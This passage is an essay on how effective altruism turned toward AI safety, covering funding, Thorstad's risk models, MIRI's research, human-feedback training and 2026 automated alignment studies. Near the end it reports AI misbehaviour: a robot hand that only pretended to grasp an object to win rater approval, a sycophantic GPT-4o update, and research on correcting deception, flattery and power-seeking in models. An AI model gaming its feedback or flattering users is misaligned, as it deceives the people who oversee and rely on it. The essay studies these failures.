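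Todd concluded from his figures for 2019 that someone unsure whether to work on global health or on an area with too few resources should "default away from global health". He added that personal fit and the skills a job would build should matter far more than the movement's overall balance.

In a long 2022 profile titled "Preventing an AI-related catastrophe", 80,000 Hours directed readers mainly to technical safety research and AI governance. A commenter on *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* objected that people could also become activists, improve computer security or start companies that made AI safer. The commenter suspected that many people outside the large AI laboratories would achieve more this way than by attempting independent research.

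80,000 Hours went further in 2025 and announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well. Its introductory guide now calls AI "the key thing to focus on today", though it still discusses global health and factory farming at length. One of its examples is Richard, who left international development policy to work for the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat.

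### How many people changed careers

The evidence that people acted on this advice is weaker than the evidence about money. The 2019 survey recorded what people were working on but did not track job changes, so it cannot show how many of the 18% switched to AI after reading 80,000 Hours and how many already worked on AI and joined the movement because it shared their concern. During the dispute over the 2018 handbook, the same doubt had come up about why the movement's staff favoured long-term causes more than other members did.

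The number of researchers is also uncertain. At the end of 2016, Google DeepMind had three or four full-time-equivalent safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. Garfinkel thought in 2018 that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI's long-term problems. Todd's estimates for 2019 imply that about 430 highly engaged effective altruists were working on AI, but the field is unlikely to have quadrupled in a year, and his category was probably much broader than Garfinkel's. 80,000 Hours now says that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, and that only tens work on many other risks. The field has clearly grown, but no one has counted its researchers the same way throughout.

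Funders paid some people to enter the field. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists between $1 million and $2.3 million for each class from 2019 to 2022. The 11 machine learning researchers in the 2022 class received an average of about $167,000 each over five years. The Long-Term Future Fund, which draws on many donors, gave smaller sums to people who wanted to study or change careers. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000. More recently, Kairos, which trains people for AI safety work, raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years.

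Money for the field has since grown faster than the number of people who can use it. In 2019 Todd thought that AI had roughly the right balance of funding and labour. By 2026 Coefficient Giving reported more promising projects than people to work on them, and it was looking for founders among the staff of AI companies. It said its main constraint was its grantmakers' time, and it had begun to let a typical grant go ahead once one person besides the investigator actively approved it. It approved an initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Such quick decisions leave less time for the kind of scrutiny Cremer and Kemp wanted, but they let young organizations start sooner.

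### Argument, technology and a few rich donors

Arguments alone did not bring in the money. Bostrom had published most of the case by 2003 and Yudkowsky had developed it by 2008, but the field was still spending less than $2 million a year in 2014. Between 2014 and 2016, *Superintelligence* put the argument in a form that mainstream researchers praised, deep learning produced impressive results, and two very rich donors became interested. Karnofsky credited both the book's reception and the progress in AI with changing his mind, so an explanation of the change should include both.

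The importance of individual donors is easier to establish. Musk's gift created most of the academic field of 2016. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune came from Facebook and Asana, provided nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money. When Bankman-Fried's company failed, a large source of funding disappeared within days, though nobody had refuted the arguments for AI safety and AI was advancing quickly. ChatGPT appeared less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. If funding had depended on the strength of the case, AI safety should have received much more money in 2023, but a comparison of public grants shows longtermist funding about 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022. Funding for global health also fell, by about 9%, so the loss of money affected the whole movement. Because of the gaps in public records described above, the true decline was probably smaller.

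Progress in AI appears to explain more of the rise since then. Coefficient Giving attributes its urgency to the rapid improvement of AI models, their growing ability to write software on their own, the revenue of AI companies and its grantmakers' daily experience with the technology. These are reasons to expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. They are not new arguments about the far future, and the view of what was at stake had stayed much the same for a decade. In 2016, Karnofsky had already tied the cause's priority to when transformative AI would arrive.

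Technology now also affects the funding more directly, by making some effective altruists rich. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, pledged a tenth of his income to Giving What We Can as a student. Moore expects that Amodei and others who became rich from AI could produce the largest increase in donations the movement has seen, though nobody knows how much will arrive or which causes will get it. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, also expects the AI boom to bring a surge in philanthropy. Coefficient Giving raised more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, over twice as much as the year before, and is enlarging organizations now so that they can use more money later. If the new donors work at AI companies, the field will depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna and more on the success of the industry whose products it is trying to make safe.

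Companies also paid for safety research, partly for commercial reasons. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller firm Conjecture together spent about $32 million a year on their safety teams, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. Some of the researchers came to the field through effective altruism. But companies that sell AI also need their products to do what customers ask, so they would have paid for part of this work even if nobody had called alignment the master problem.

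## Whether aligned AI would solve the other problems in time

Many longtermists rely on a version of the problem-solver argument even when they are not comparing alignment with bed nets. They expect an aligned AI to deal with the other threats to human survival, and to keep doing so for millions of years. In 2022 the philosopher David Thorstad, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, showed how much of the case for reducing existential risk depends on such an expectation.

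### A constant risk makes for a short future

The Stern Review, a report on climate change for the British government, put the chance that humanity dies out at 0.1% a year. If that risk never changed, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the EA Forum, calculates that humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 years. Bostrom's argument from astronomical waste looks much weaker on these figures, because cutting the risk of losing civilization by one percentage point would gain ten years in expectation, compared with ten million if civilization could last a billion years.

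Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, worked through the general case, and published a revised version in 2023 as *High risk, low reward*. He started from a model of Toby Ord's in which every century has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction:

> value of the future = value of one century × (1 − risk per century) ÷ risk per century

If existential risk is 20% a century, slightly above Ord's estimate for this century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present, compared with nearly 1,000 if the risk is 0.1% a century.

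If the risk is 20% per century, halving it for the present century only raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points. Surviving is worth five centuries (this one and the four to come), so the gain is half a century. If the risk is 2%, halving it raises the chance of survival by only one point, but surviving is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. The higher risk and the shorter future cancel out. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth just one century.

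A century of human life is still very valuable, but a small reduction in risk no longer outweighs everything else. Thorstad pointed out that cutting the risk by one trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, which might be less valuable than lifting several people out of poverty.

He then tried to rescue the larger claim by changing the model. If each century is much better than the last, cutting this century's risk by a tenth can be worth almost 50,000 times the value of the present century, but only when the risk is as low as 0.2%. At 20%, it is worth less than five times that value. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, which nobody knows how to do, would be worth about half the value of the present century at 20%. In these models, greater danger makes reducing the risk less valuable or leaves its value unchanged, although people who think humanity is in great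 danger usually take that as a reason to put existential risk first. Vanderbilt University stated the result in a 2023 title, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*.

### How AI could end the time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis is the one good way Thorstad found to combine high risk now with an enormously valuable future. The table gives his figures for the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, as multiples of the present century's value.

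| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Reducing existential risk is highly valuable only if the danger passes soon and the risk then falls very low. *High risk, low reward* compares humanity's situation to that of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts one weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

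Thorstad examined three reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, for instance more patient and more united. Thorstad answered that a single government uniting the largest countries would serve a population at most about twenty times as large as each country's government serves now, while risk would have to fall by a far larger factor. Leopold Aschenbrenner had modelled societies that spend more on safety as they grow richer. Thorstad objected that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most of the risk that worries longtermists comes from new technology. He also doubted that settling other planets would help enough, because it protects mainly against natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which make up a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total risk.

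In a footnote to both versions, Thorstad set aside a fourth reason, that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. He said the question was too difficult to address in one paper. But if he was right about the other three, someone who thinks the present risk is high has little reason except AI to expect it to fall. AI is also the only one of the four that could plausibly take effect within decades. If aligned AI ended the danger by 2100 and left a risk of 0.01% a century, the cut in the table would be worth about 200 centuries.

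Some longtermists do argue that aligned AI would solve other problems. *Charting the precipice*, a 2023 report from Rethink Priorities, a research organization in the movement, quotes several of them. Carl Shulman thought it more than 50% likely that civilization would reach a state in which the rate of catastrophe was close to zero, partly because aligned AI would block "threats from misaligned AI (and many other things)". Another writer expected a future without AI to be "short and grim", most likely because people would kill themselves with synthetic biology. For people who hold this view, the belief that aligned AI would solve other problems is part of why survival is worth so much, and it also affects how they rank bed nets.

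### Replies to Thorstad

*Extinction risk and longtermism* disputes the assumption that extinction risk is constant. It argues that superintelligence is mainly a step risk, meaning one tied to a single transition, so counting it again every century exaggerates the danger. It adds that we don't know the true rate of risk, and suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something, perhaps a benign superintelligence, will secure humanity's survival for good.

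Even a small chance of a very long future greatly increases the value of preventing a catastrophe. If there is a 95% chance that humanity can expect 1,000 years and a 5% chance that it can expect a billion, the average is about 50 million years. Cutting the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point then gains about 500,000 years, compared with ten if humanity could expect only 1,000. When a reader asked why the figure should be 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement. At 0.5%, the gain would still be about 50,000 years.

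This is a good reply to anyone who treats constant risk as certain. However, it assumes that the work would reduce risk as much in worlds where humanity later becomes safe as in worlds that stay dangerous. If the work mainly prevents disasters in the dangerous worlds, another disaster will probably follow and the gain will be small. The reply also makes the conclusion depend on the 5%, which nobody can check against a record.

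Rethink Priorities tried to work out what that probability depends on by breaking the case into 18 premises. These included that people will probably deploy some misaligned AI that seeks power, that aligned AI will be capable enough to deal with the other existential risks, and that the future will not contain too much animal suffering. It did not claim that all 18 were necessary and did not assign them probabilities, but it thought low credence in the whole case was reasonable. Anyone relying on this case alone would at least have to be comfortable acting on a probability below 1%. It also acknowledged that a 10% chance could be enough to put existential risk first, given the number of lives at stake. The difference between 5% and 0.5% therefore matters most to people like Karnofsky, who distrust arguments that multiply large stakes by small probabilities.

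Some of the failures Rethink Priorities describes don't involve misaligned AI. People might become richer without becoming safer. Aligned AI might advance bioengineering and other dangerous technologies faster than people learn to control them. Humanity might get through this dangerous period with AI's help and then enter another.

Thorstad has since taken up part of the question he left out. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he disputed the hypothesis that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds our own. If he is right, a system able to manage every risk on Earth is further away than Shulman supposed. But a much weaker system might still cut some of the risk substantially, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or helping inspectors verify a treaty.

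Nobody can observe whether risk stays low for a million years, so the nearest available evidence will be whether AI reduces dangers that already exist. Ten years after AI systems begin to do most scientific research, Shulman's view will look better if accidental releases from laboratories have become rarer and countries can check one another's weapons programmes more easily. Thorstad's doubts will look stronger if that research has produced more ways to kill large numbers of people and no matching defences.

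### Poverty

Donors who care about people alive today need less from AI, but it does have to reach those people while they are still alive.

The world already produces enough to end extreme poverty. Output per person is many times the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day, yet hundreds of millions of people live below it. Economic growth has reduced poverty in the past, most notably in China, but largely by raising what poor people could earn from their work. Advanced AI could raise output by replacing workers. A farmer in Malawi who owns no shares in an AI company would then benefit only if goods became cheaper, if her government could tax some of the new wealth, or if people elsewhere gave some of it away.

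A big enough boom would offset a good deal of inequality. If world output rose tenfold and the share going to the poorest people halved, they would still be five times as rich, though they would gain nothing if their share fell to a tenth of what it had been. Bostrom is right that even a tiny share of a vast fortune would be enough, but somebody has to hand over that share, and governments in rich countries have recently been cutting foreign aid.

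Some benefits could arrive without any transfer of money. Reliable medical advice from a phone is worth more to someone with no doctor nearby than to someone in Zurich. But the advice is of limited use if the patient can't afford the medicine or the local clinic has run out of it.

The incomes of the poorest tenth of humanity will be the clearest test of whether aligned AI reduces poverty without a separate effort. If they rise roughly in line with world output during the first decade of rapid growth driven by AI, without a large increase in aid, growth alone will have spread most of the gains. If they stay flat while output doubles, reducing poverty will still require dedicated donors, though there will be far more money to raise. Someone who expects the second outcome could reasonably start building institutions for sharing the wealth now, since alignment research does not provide them.

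### Disease

Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that learns to program cells concerns the invention of treatments, which can be a small part of the delay in getting them to patients. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it in December. Testing and manufacture took almost all the time in between, so an AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved only days. By December 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine.

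Many diseases have had treatments for decades. Doctors have had a measles vaccine since 1963, but measles still kills about 100,000 people a year, mostly unvaccinated children. The World Health Organization first recommended a malaria vaccine for wide use in 2021. Researchers had created that vaccine in 1987.

Even a very clever designer would struggle to shorten some of these delays. To learn whether a vaccine works, researchers have to wait until enough people in the comparison group fall ill. Covid was spreading so fast that this took only months, but a drug meant to prevent dementia might take years to test unless an early sign in the blood or brain reliably predicts the disease.

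AI could still help a great deal with testing. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. If AI could predict which ones would fail, researchers would waste fewer years testing them, even if each trial took as long as before. With a good enough model of the body, AI might eventually predict a drug's effects so accurately that regulators would accept much smaller trials, though they would first need to see a long run of correct predictions.

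Suppose, using an invented timeline, that a better malaria treatment would normally take 12 years, with four for discovery, six for trials and two for manufacture and delivery. If AI made discovery instantaneous and halved the other stages, the treatment would arrive in four years instead of 12. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so about 2.4 million would still die in the meantime, though bed nets could save many of them.

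Two measurements would show how far the problem-solver argument holds for disease: the share of AI-designed drugs that succeed in human trials, compared with the usual one in ten, and the time between a successful trial and the treatment's arrival in rural clinics. The success rate could rise quickly while the delay hardly changed, in which case AI would mainly help people who already have good hospitals.

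### Engineered pandemics

AI could increase the risk of pandemics before it reduces it, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defences have to be in place in many countries. Rethink Priorities considers it possible that, before transformative AI arrives, the ability to cause an extinction-level pandemic will far exceed the ability to stop one. Alignment in the narrow sense, in which an AI does what its user asks, does not rule this out. Such an AI will help a terrorist as well as a vaccine designer unless its makers also train it to refuse, and anyone who can modify the model may be able to remove that training.

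The best direct evidence on novices comes from "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (Hong et al., 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over the summer of 2025, participants used either the internet alone or the internet and AI models to attempt laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it.

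That difference is a single person, so it gives no reason to think that AI made people worse. Participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also consistent with anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. The trial is reassuring about mid-2025 models used by beginners. It provides little evidence about later models, or about trained biologists, who already know how to handle cells.

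System cards, the documents that AI companies publish with new models, are more worrying but harder to check. In its February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treats the model as "High" in biology, a level for systems that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

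These are companies' judgements about their own products, and they rely heavily on tests of knowledge and planning. The trial suggests that good answers from a model do not always lead to good work in the laboratory. A company may also classify a model cautiously because it has not ruled out a danger, without having shown that the danger exists. We also cannot infer from a model's risk without safeguards how much risk remains when they are on. Still, Anthropic's statement is consistent with the trial, since the statement concerns well-resourced groups and the trial concerns beginners.

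We would learn much more about attackers by repeating the trial with 2026 models and including a group of trained biologists working on harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. For defenders, the useful measurement is how long it takes to detect an unfamiliar pathogen and protect most people against it. If AI cuts that time to a few weeks, and does so before it gives attackers serious help, the protection will have arrived in time. If AI instead helps attackers five years before it helps defenders, and the extra risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, that gap adds about a 5% chance of catastrophe. People who work on biosecurity before AI can do the job are trying to close that gap.

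### Animals and digital minds

Most people agree on what solving poverty or disease would look like, but they disagree about animals. An AI aligned with its customers could design cheap, convincing animal-free meat, which might end factory farming without changing anyone's moral views. The same AI could also make factory farms cheaper to run. Either would count as doing what its customers asked, and more customers want cheap meat than want better treatment of animals.

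Wild animals have even less to gain from ordinary demand. Many suffer from hunger, parasites and disease, but few people think anyone should intervene, and an AI directed to preserve nature as it is would not relieve that suffering. Rethink Priorities lists this among the ways the case for aligned AI could fail. In its scenario, aligned AI cannot overcome the political and technical barriers to helping animals, and continued animal suffering makes the future bad on balance.

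Digital minds are a problem AI would create. If some future AI systems could suffer, aligning them with human wishes would not by itself protect them, and the companies that owned them would lose money if the systems had legal rights. A system trained to serve might also say it was content whether or not it was, so its testimony would be poor evidence.

A supporter of the problem-solver argument could reply that aligned AI would help people think more clearly about ethics, and that they would then choose to treat animals and digital minds well. They might, but they would have to want that help and ask for it before making decisions that are hard to reverse. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against assuming that a future in which humanity survives will be either nearly as good as possible or nearly worthless. Different groups may control different parts of the future's resources,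 and some may use their share far better than others. If so, changing people's values could do a lot of good even after alignment has succeeded.

For farmed animals, we can watch whether meat made without animals becomes cheaper than chicken, and whether people then buy it. If both happen, aligned AI could end most factory farming without a moral campaign. No comparable test exists for digital minds. Researchers don't agree on what would show that a machine can suffer, so even a benevolent AI company could not yet tell whether it had solved the problem.

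### Problems that arrive before the help does

In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse considered whether aligned AI would arrive in time to help with these problems. They argued that AI able to speed up research could bring a century's worth of technological progress within a few years, so new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships and the disputes over space and digital beings could arrive in quick succession. People could leave some of these challenges to future AI systems, they wrote, but not all, because some would arrive before superintelligence could help and some decisions would be hard to undo. They concluded that preparing for advanced AI required more than aligning it.

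The history of nuclear weapons shows why the speed matters. The United States tested the first bomb in 1945, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. If technology had moved ten times as fast and diplomacy had not, those 23 years would have brought 230 years' worth of new inventions, each perhaps needing its own treaty. AI could draft the treaties quickly, but governments would still have to trust one another enough to sign them.

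Some agreements may also be possible only in advance. Countries might agree to share the resources of space while none of them knows who will get there first. Once one country has a clear lead, it has much less reason to sign, and a superintelligence that faithfully served that country might advise against signing.

The opposing argument is that slow projects are worth less if AI is coming soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse list many challenges, but this does not show that people can do anything useful about each of them in the few years available. A new university department might take ten years to produce its first good ideas, by which time AI could be producing better ones every day. On this view, people should concentrate on alignment and whatever else must be in place before AI becomes very powerful, and leave the rest.

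Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different projects. Suppose AI makes a new kind of biological weapon possible in 2031, and superintelligence can defend everyone against it from 2036. If a network for detecting new pathogens is ready in 2030, it would protect people for the whole five years, but one that is ready in 2040 would be useless unless superintelligence came later than expected.

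Shorter timelines can raise or lower the priority of other causes. If both dates in the example came three years earlier, the dangerous period would still last five years, but a network ready in 2030 would miss the first two, so a biosecurity donor would have reason to spend faster. If only superintelligence came earlier, the dangerous period would shrink and the donor would have less reason to spend at all. The gap between the two dates matters more than either date alone, but forecasters have worked far harder on when superintelligence will arrive than on what AI will make possible in the years just before it.

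## Whether early work could change how AI turned out

Muehlhauser thought the most dubious step in his argument was the claim that Friendly AI research was the most promising way to influence superintelligence. Nobody could check that claim when he made it in 2013. After more than a decade of alignment research, the record is mixed. The mathematics MIRI worked on has had little visible effect on the AI systems people use, while a training method that alignment researchers published in 2017 helped produce ChatGPT.

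### MIRI's bet on mathematics

MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach that year and concentrate on mathematical problems in the theory of Friendly AI. It expected mathematicians to take up a clearly stated problem whether or not they worried about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on one draft result within hours after it appeared online.

One of these problems was the "Löbian obstacle". Imagine an AI that acts only after proving that an action is safe, and that wants to build a better version of itself that follows the same rule. It would first like to establish that whatever the new version proves safe really is safe. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 gets in the way. It applies to any system of proof strong enough for arithmetic:

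> if the system proves "if P has a proof in this system, then P is true", the system also proves P

The AI can therefore trust a proof by its successor only if it could have proved the same thing itself. It would have to check each of the successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor. It could trust a successor that used a weaker system of proof, but then each generation could prove less than the last.

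The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* called this work "highly reliable agent designs". The goal was an AI that would reason well and pursue its objectives even in situations its programmers had not foreseen. The agenda argued that researchers could already make progress on the foundations, which would make aligned systems easier to build later.

According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 researchers attended five workshops, and Muehlhauser thought MIRI had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI that year as it had from 2000 to 2012. But the workshops led to less independent research than he had hoped. Only three participants held faculty positions, and leading researchers often told him that MIRI's work was not formal enough or took too much effort to follow.

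Some people also doubted that the mathematics would fit the AI that people built. At the October 2013 meeting that Open Philanthropy transcribed, Muehlhauser said the easiest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI wanted a different design, with safety built in from the start. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it included a component, such as a vision system, that had learned from data and nobody could fully understand. Jacob Steinhardt, another AI researcher there, thought the more safety research people did, the later in a project they could add its results.

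Yudkowsky answered that 10,000 tests in simulation are weak evidence of how a system will behave when first used in the real world, because the conditions are different. An AI that rewrites its own code could also make a mistake that permanently changes its aims. These worries still apply to AI that learns from data, but that doesn't mean a theory of ideal reasoning would solve them.

### Dewey's doubts

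Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his assessment of MIRI's research programme in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for it. He agreed that everyone should be very worried about an advanced AI if nobody could describe what it was doing well enough to be confident that it was aligned, but he doubted that MIRI's approach would provide such a description.

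Dewey knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to design or repair a working AI system. The programme also had few strong supporters among AI researchers, even among those who took the risks seriously. He put the chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20% if it matured and researchers did little other alignment work, and at about 10% after allowing for other work.

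He instead preferred training AI to reason and make decisions from human examples and feedback, an idea he took largely from Paul Christiano. This suited the methods AI researchers already used. It also didn't require a perfect model of human values, since an AI with only a vague understanding of people could guess that they would not approve of being killed.

Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser at MIRI, replied that small early choices can cause trouble for decades. In the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers are still fixing the security flaws that resulted. Soares wanted the designers of an AI to understand it well enough to avoid mistakes of that kind, though he did not think it needed a proof of safety before anyone could run it.

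Dewey still thought somebody should fund the work, because few others would, and he considered MIRI about the right size. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a summary of his post, quotes a similar defence from the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, who valued MIRI's research because it relied on assumptions that no other group was exploring. A one in ten chance of significantly reducing the risk of catastrophe could easily be worth a few million dollars a year. But on Dewey's figures, MIRI's mathematics was a reasonable long shot that was noticeably less promising than the best available way to influence AI.

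### MIRI changes course

By the time Dewey wrote, MIRI had moved its largest effort elsewhere. In 2017 it started a mostly unpublished line of research that looked for ways to build AI without relying on standard machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". He was not sure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

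That verdict did not cover the older mathematical work, which a small team continued. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still described it as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. But MIRI's leaders had become gloomy about the whole field. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that researchers, "including at MIRI", had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most were not working on the core difficulties.

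MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* named public communication and policy change as MIRI's new top priority, a return to the outreach it had scaled back in 2013. In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, one reader asked for a post-mortem on the 2013 decision. Others complained that researchers who had left MIRI still had no institution where they could continue the mathematical work. According to MIRI (2025), technical research was its main focus until about 2022.

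Some people thought MIRI was giving up too early. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update, arguing that research was what MIRI did best. A reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they did not need it. A breakthrough could still come, but a donor choosing between causes in 2013 needed some reason to expect one in time, and MIRI itself no longer expected it.

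### Learning from human feedback

Christiano helped develop MIRI's mathematics as a research associate in 2013. In 2017 he, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". They wanted to train AI systems to do things that people can recognize but can't easily define, such as a good backflip.

In their method, a simulated robot starts by moving more or less at random. A person watches two short clips of it and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. A second program, the reward model, learns to score the clips so that the scores predict the person's choices:

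> chance that the person prefers clip A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If clips A and B have equal scores, the person is predicted to prefer each one half the time. If A scores one point more than B, the person is predicted to prefer A about 73% of the time. The robot practises whatever earns a high score, the person compares some new clips, and the process repeats. The robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

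OpenAI later used the same idea to train language models. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback", had people write examples of good answers and rank answers from a version of GPT-3. Human judges preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November. Other leading companies adopted the method or variations on it.

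This is the clearest case of early alignment work being used in practice, though its effect is hard to measure. Researchers had trained simpler systems on human ratings before 2017, and any company selling a chatbot would have wanted it to follow instructions, so the paper may have brought the method forward by only a few years. The paper also came out of leading AI laboratories, which were already using the kind of technology they would later sell. The case therefore supports Karnofsky's 2016 position, that early work is useful if current methods are likely to last, more than it supports MIRI's decision to start from the foundations.

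The method makes a model behave in ways that its raters approve of, in situations similar to those in its training, but it does not ensure that the model deserves their approval. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People are easier to fool when the work is too difficult for them to check, and they also like flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it agreed with users too readily, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

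Feedback does not settle whose wishes the model should follow, either. When users asked for toxic text, Ouyang's model wrote more of it than GPT-3 did. And as Yudkowsky argued in 2013, good behavior in training is only weak evidence of how a model would behave if it became far more capable than the people rating it.

### Did the movement speed up the race?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helps chatbots follow instructions, which makes them easier to sell. In "Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research" (2023), Christiano answered critics who thought his method had hastened dangerous AI by making it profitable. He replied that training models to imitate good examples worked almost as well commercially, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought researchers needed to get basic methods working before they could study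 harder problems. But if companies would have adopted the method anyway, its benefit to safety was also smaller than it looks.

A more serious charge is that the wider movement helped to accelerate human-level AI. In February 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate it. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind to find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was taunting a critic, but Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. MIRI also acknowledges that its original goal, in 2000, was to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible.

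Money from people close to the movement mattered most at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, of $580 million, in 2022. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was small compared with the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019.

Much of the progress would have happened without any of these people. A group at the University of Toronto set off the boom in deep learning with an image-recognition system in 2012, and researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017. The movement more plausibly affected the pace of competition. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's management declared a "code red" and hurried to release a rival. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited longer to release its own chatbots.

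In "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), Anthropic defended its approach by arguing that some safety problems may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to them. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to start the chatbot boom, which is evidence of restraint. But it has since released some of the world's strongest models, and each one gives its rivals a reason to move faster.

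AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* reports an argument by Scott Alexander that criticizing AI companies would mostly discourage the most careful ones, leaving reckless ones to develop advanced AI first. This argument depends on the careful companies staying careful under commercial pressure.

Wei Dai, who had attended MIRI's decision theory workshop in 2010, questioned the earlier plan for MIRI to build a Friendly AI itself. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he expected its defenders to say that nobody in 2013 could have known how hard alignment was, so the plan was worth trying in case it proved easy. One commenter, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, did not recognize building a Friendly AI as the main plan. He remembered them trying to solve alignment, build a field around it and help powerful people make better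 decisions. Another pointed out that MIRI could have given the talks and made the introductions that may have helped DeepMind without planning to build an AI, and could have planned to build one without them.

The movement probably did speed AI up, though nobody can say by how much. I think it did so more by persuading ambitious people that human-level AI was possible than by providing money. How much harm this did depends on what people would have done with the extra time. MIRI now thinks the world needs time more than anything else, so by its standards even a small acceleration could outweigh the good its theorems did. Someone who thinks alignment research needs capable models to study would regret losing a year before 2020 much less than losing a year just before superintelligence.

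Anyone who accepts the pass-through argument has to count these side effects in full, because on that view helping to start an AI company could do enormous good or enormous harm.

### Alignment in 2026

Researchers have started to use AI to work on alignment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that help build their successors can also help align them. The study behind it, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, says that human researchers are the bottleneck because the field has far more promising ideas than people to try them.

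A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of AI agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception, flattery and seeking power. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. For all ten problems, their top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods worked on larger models too.

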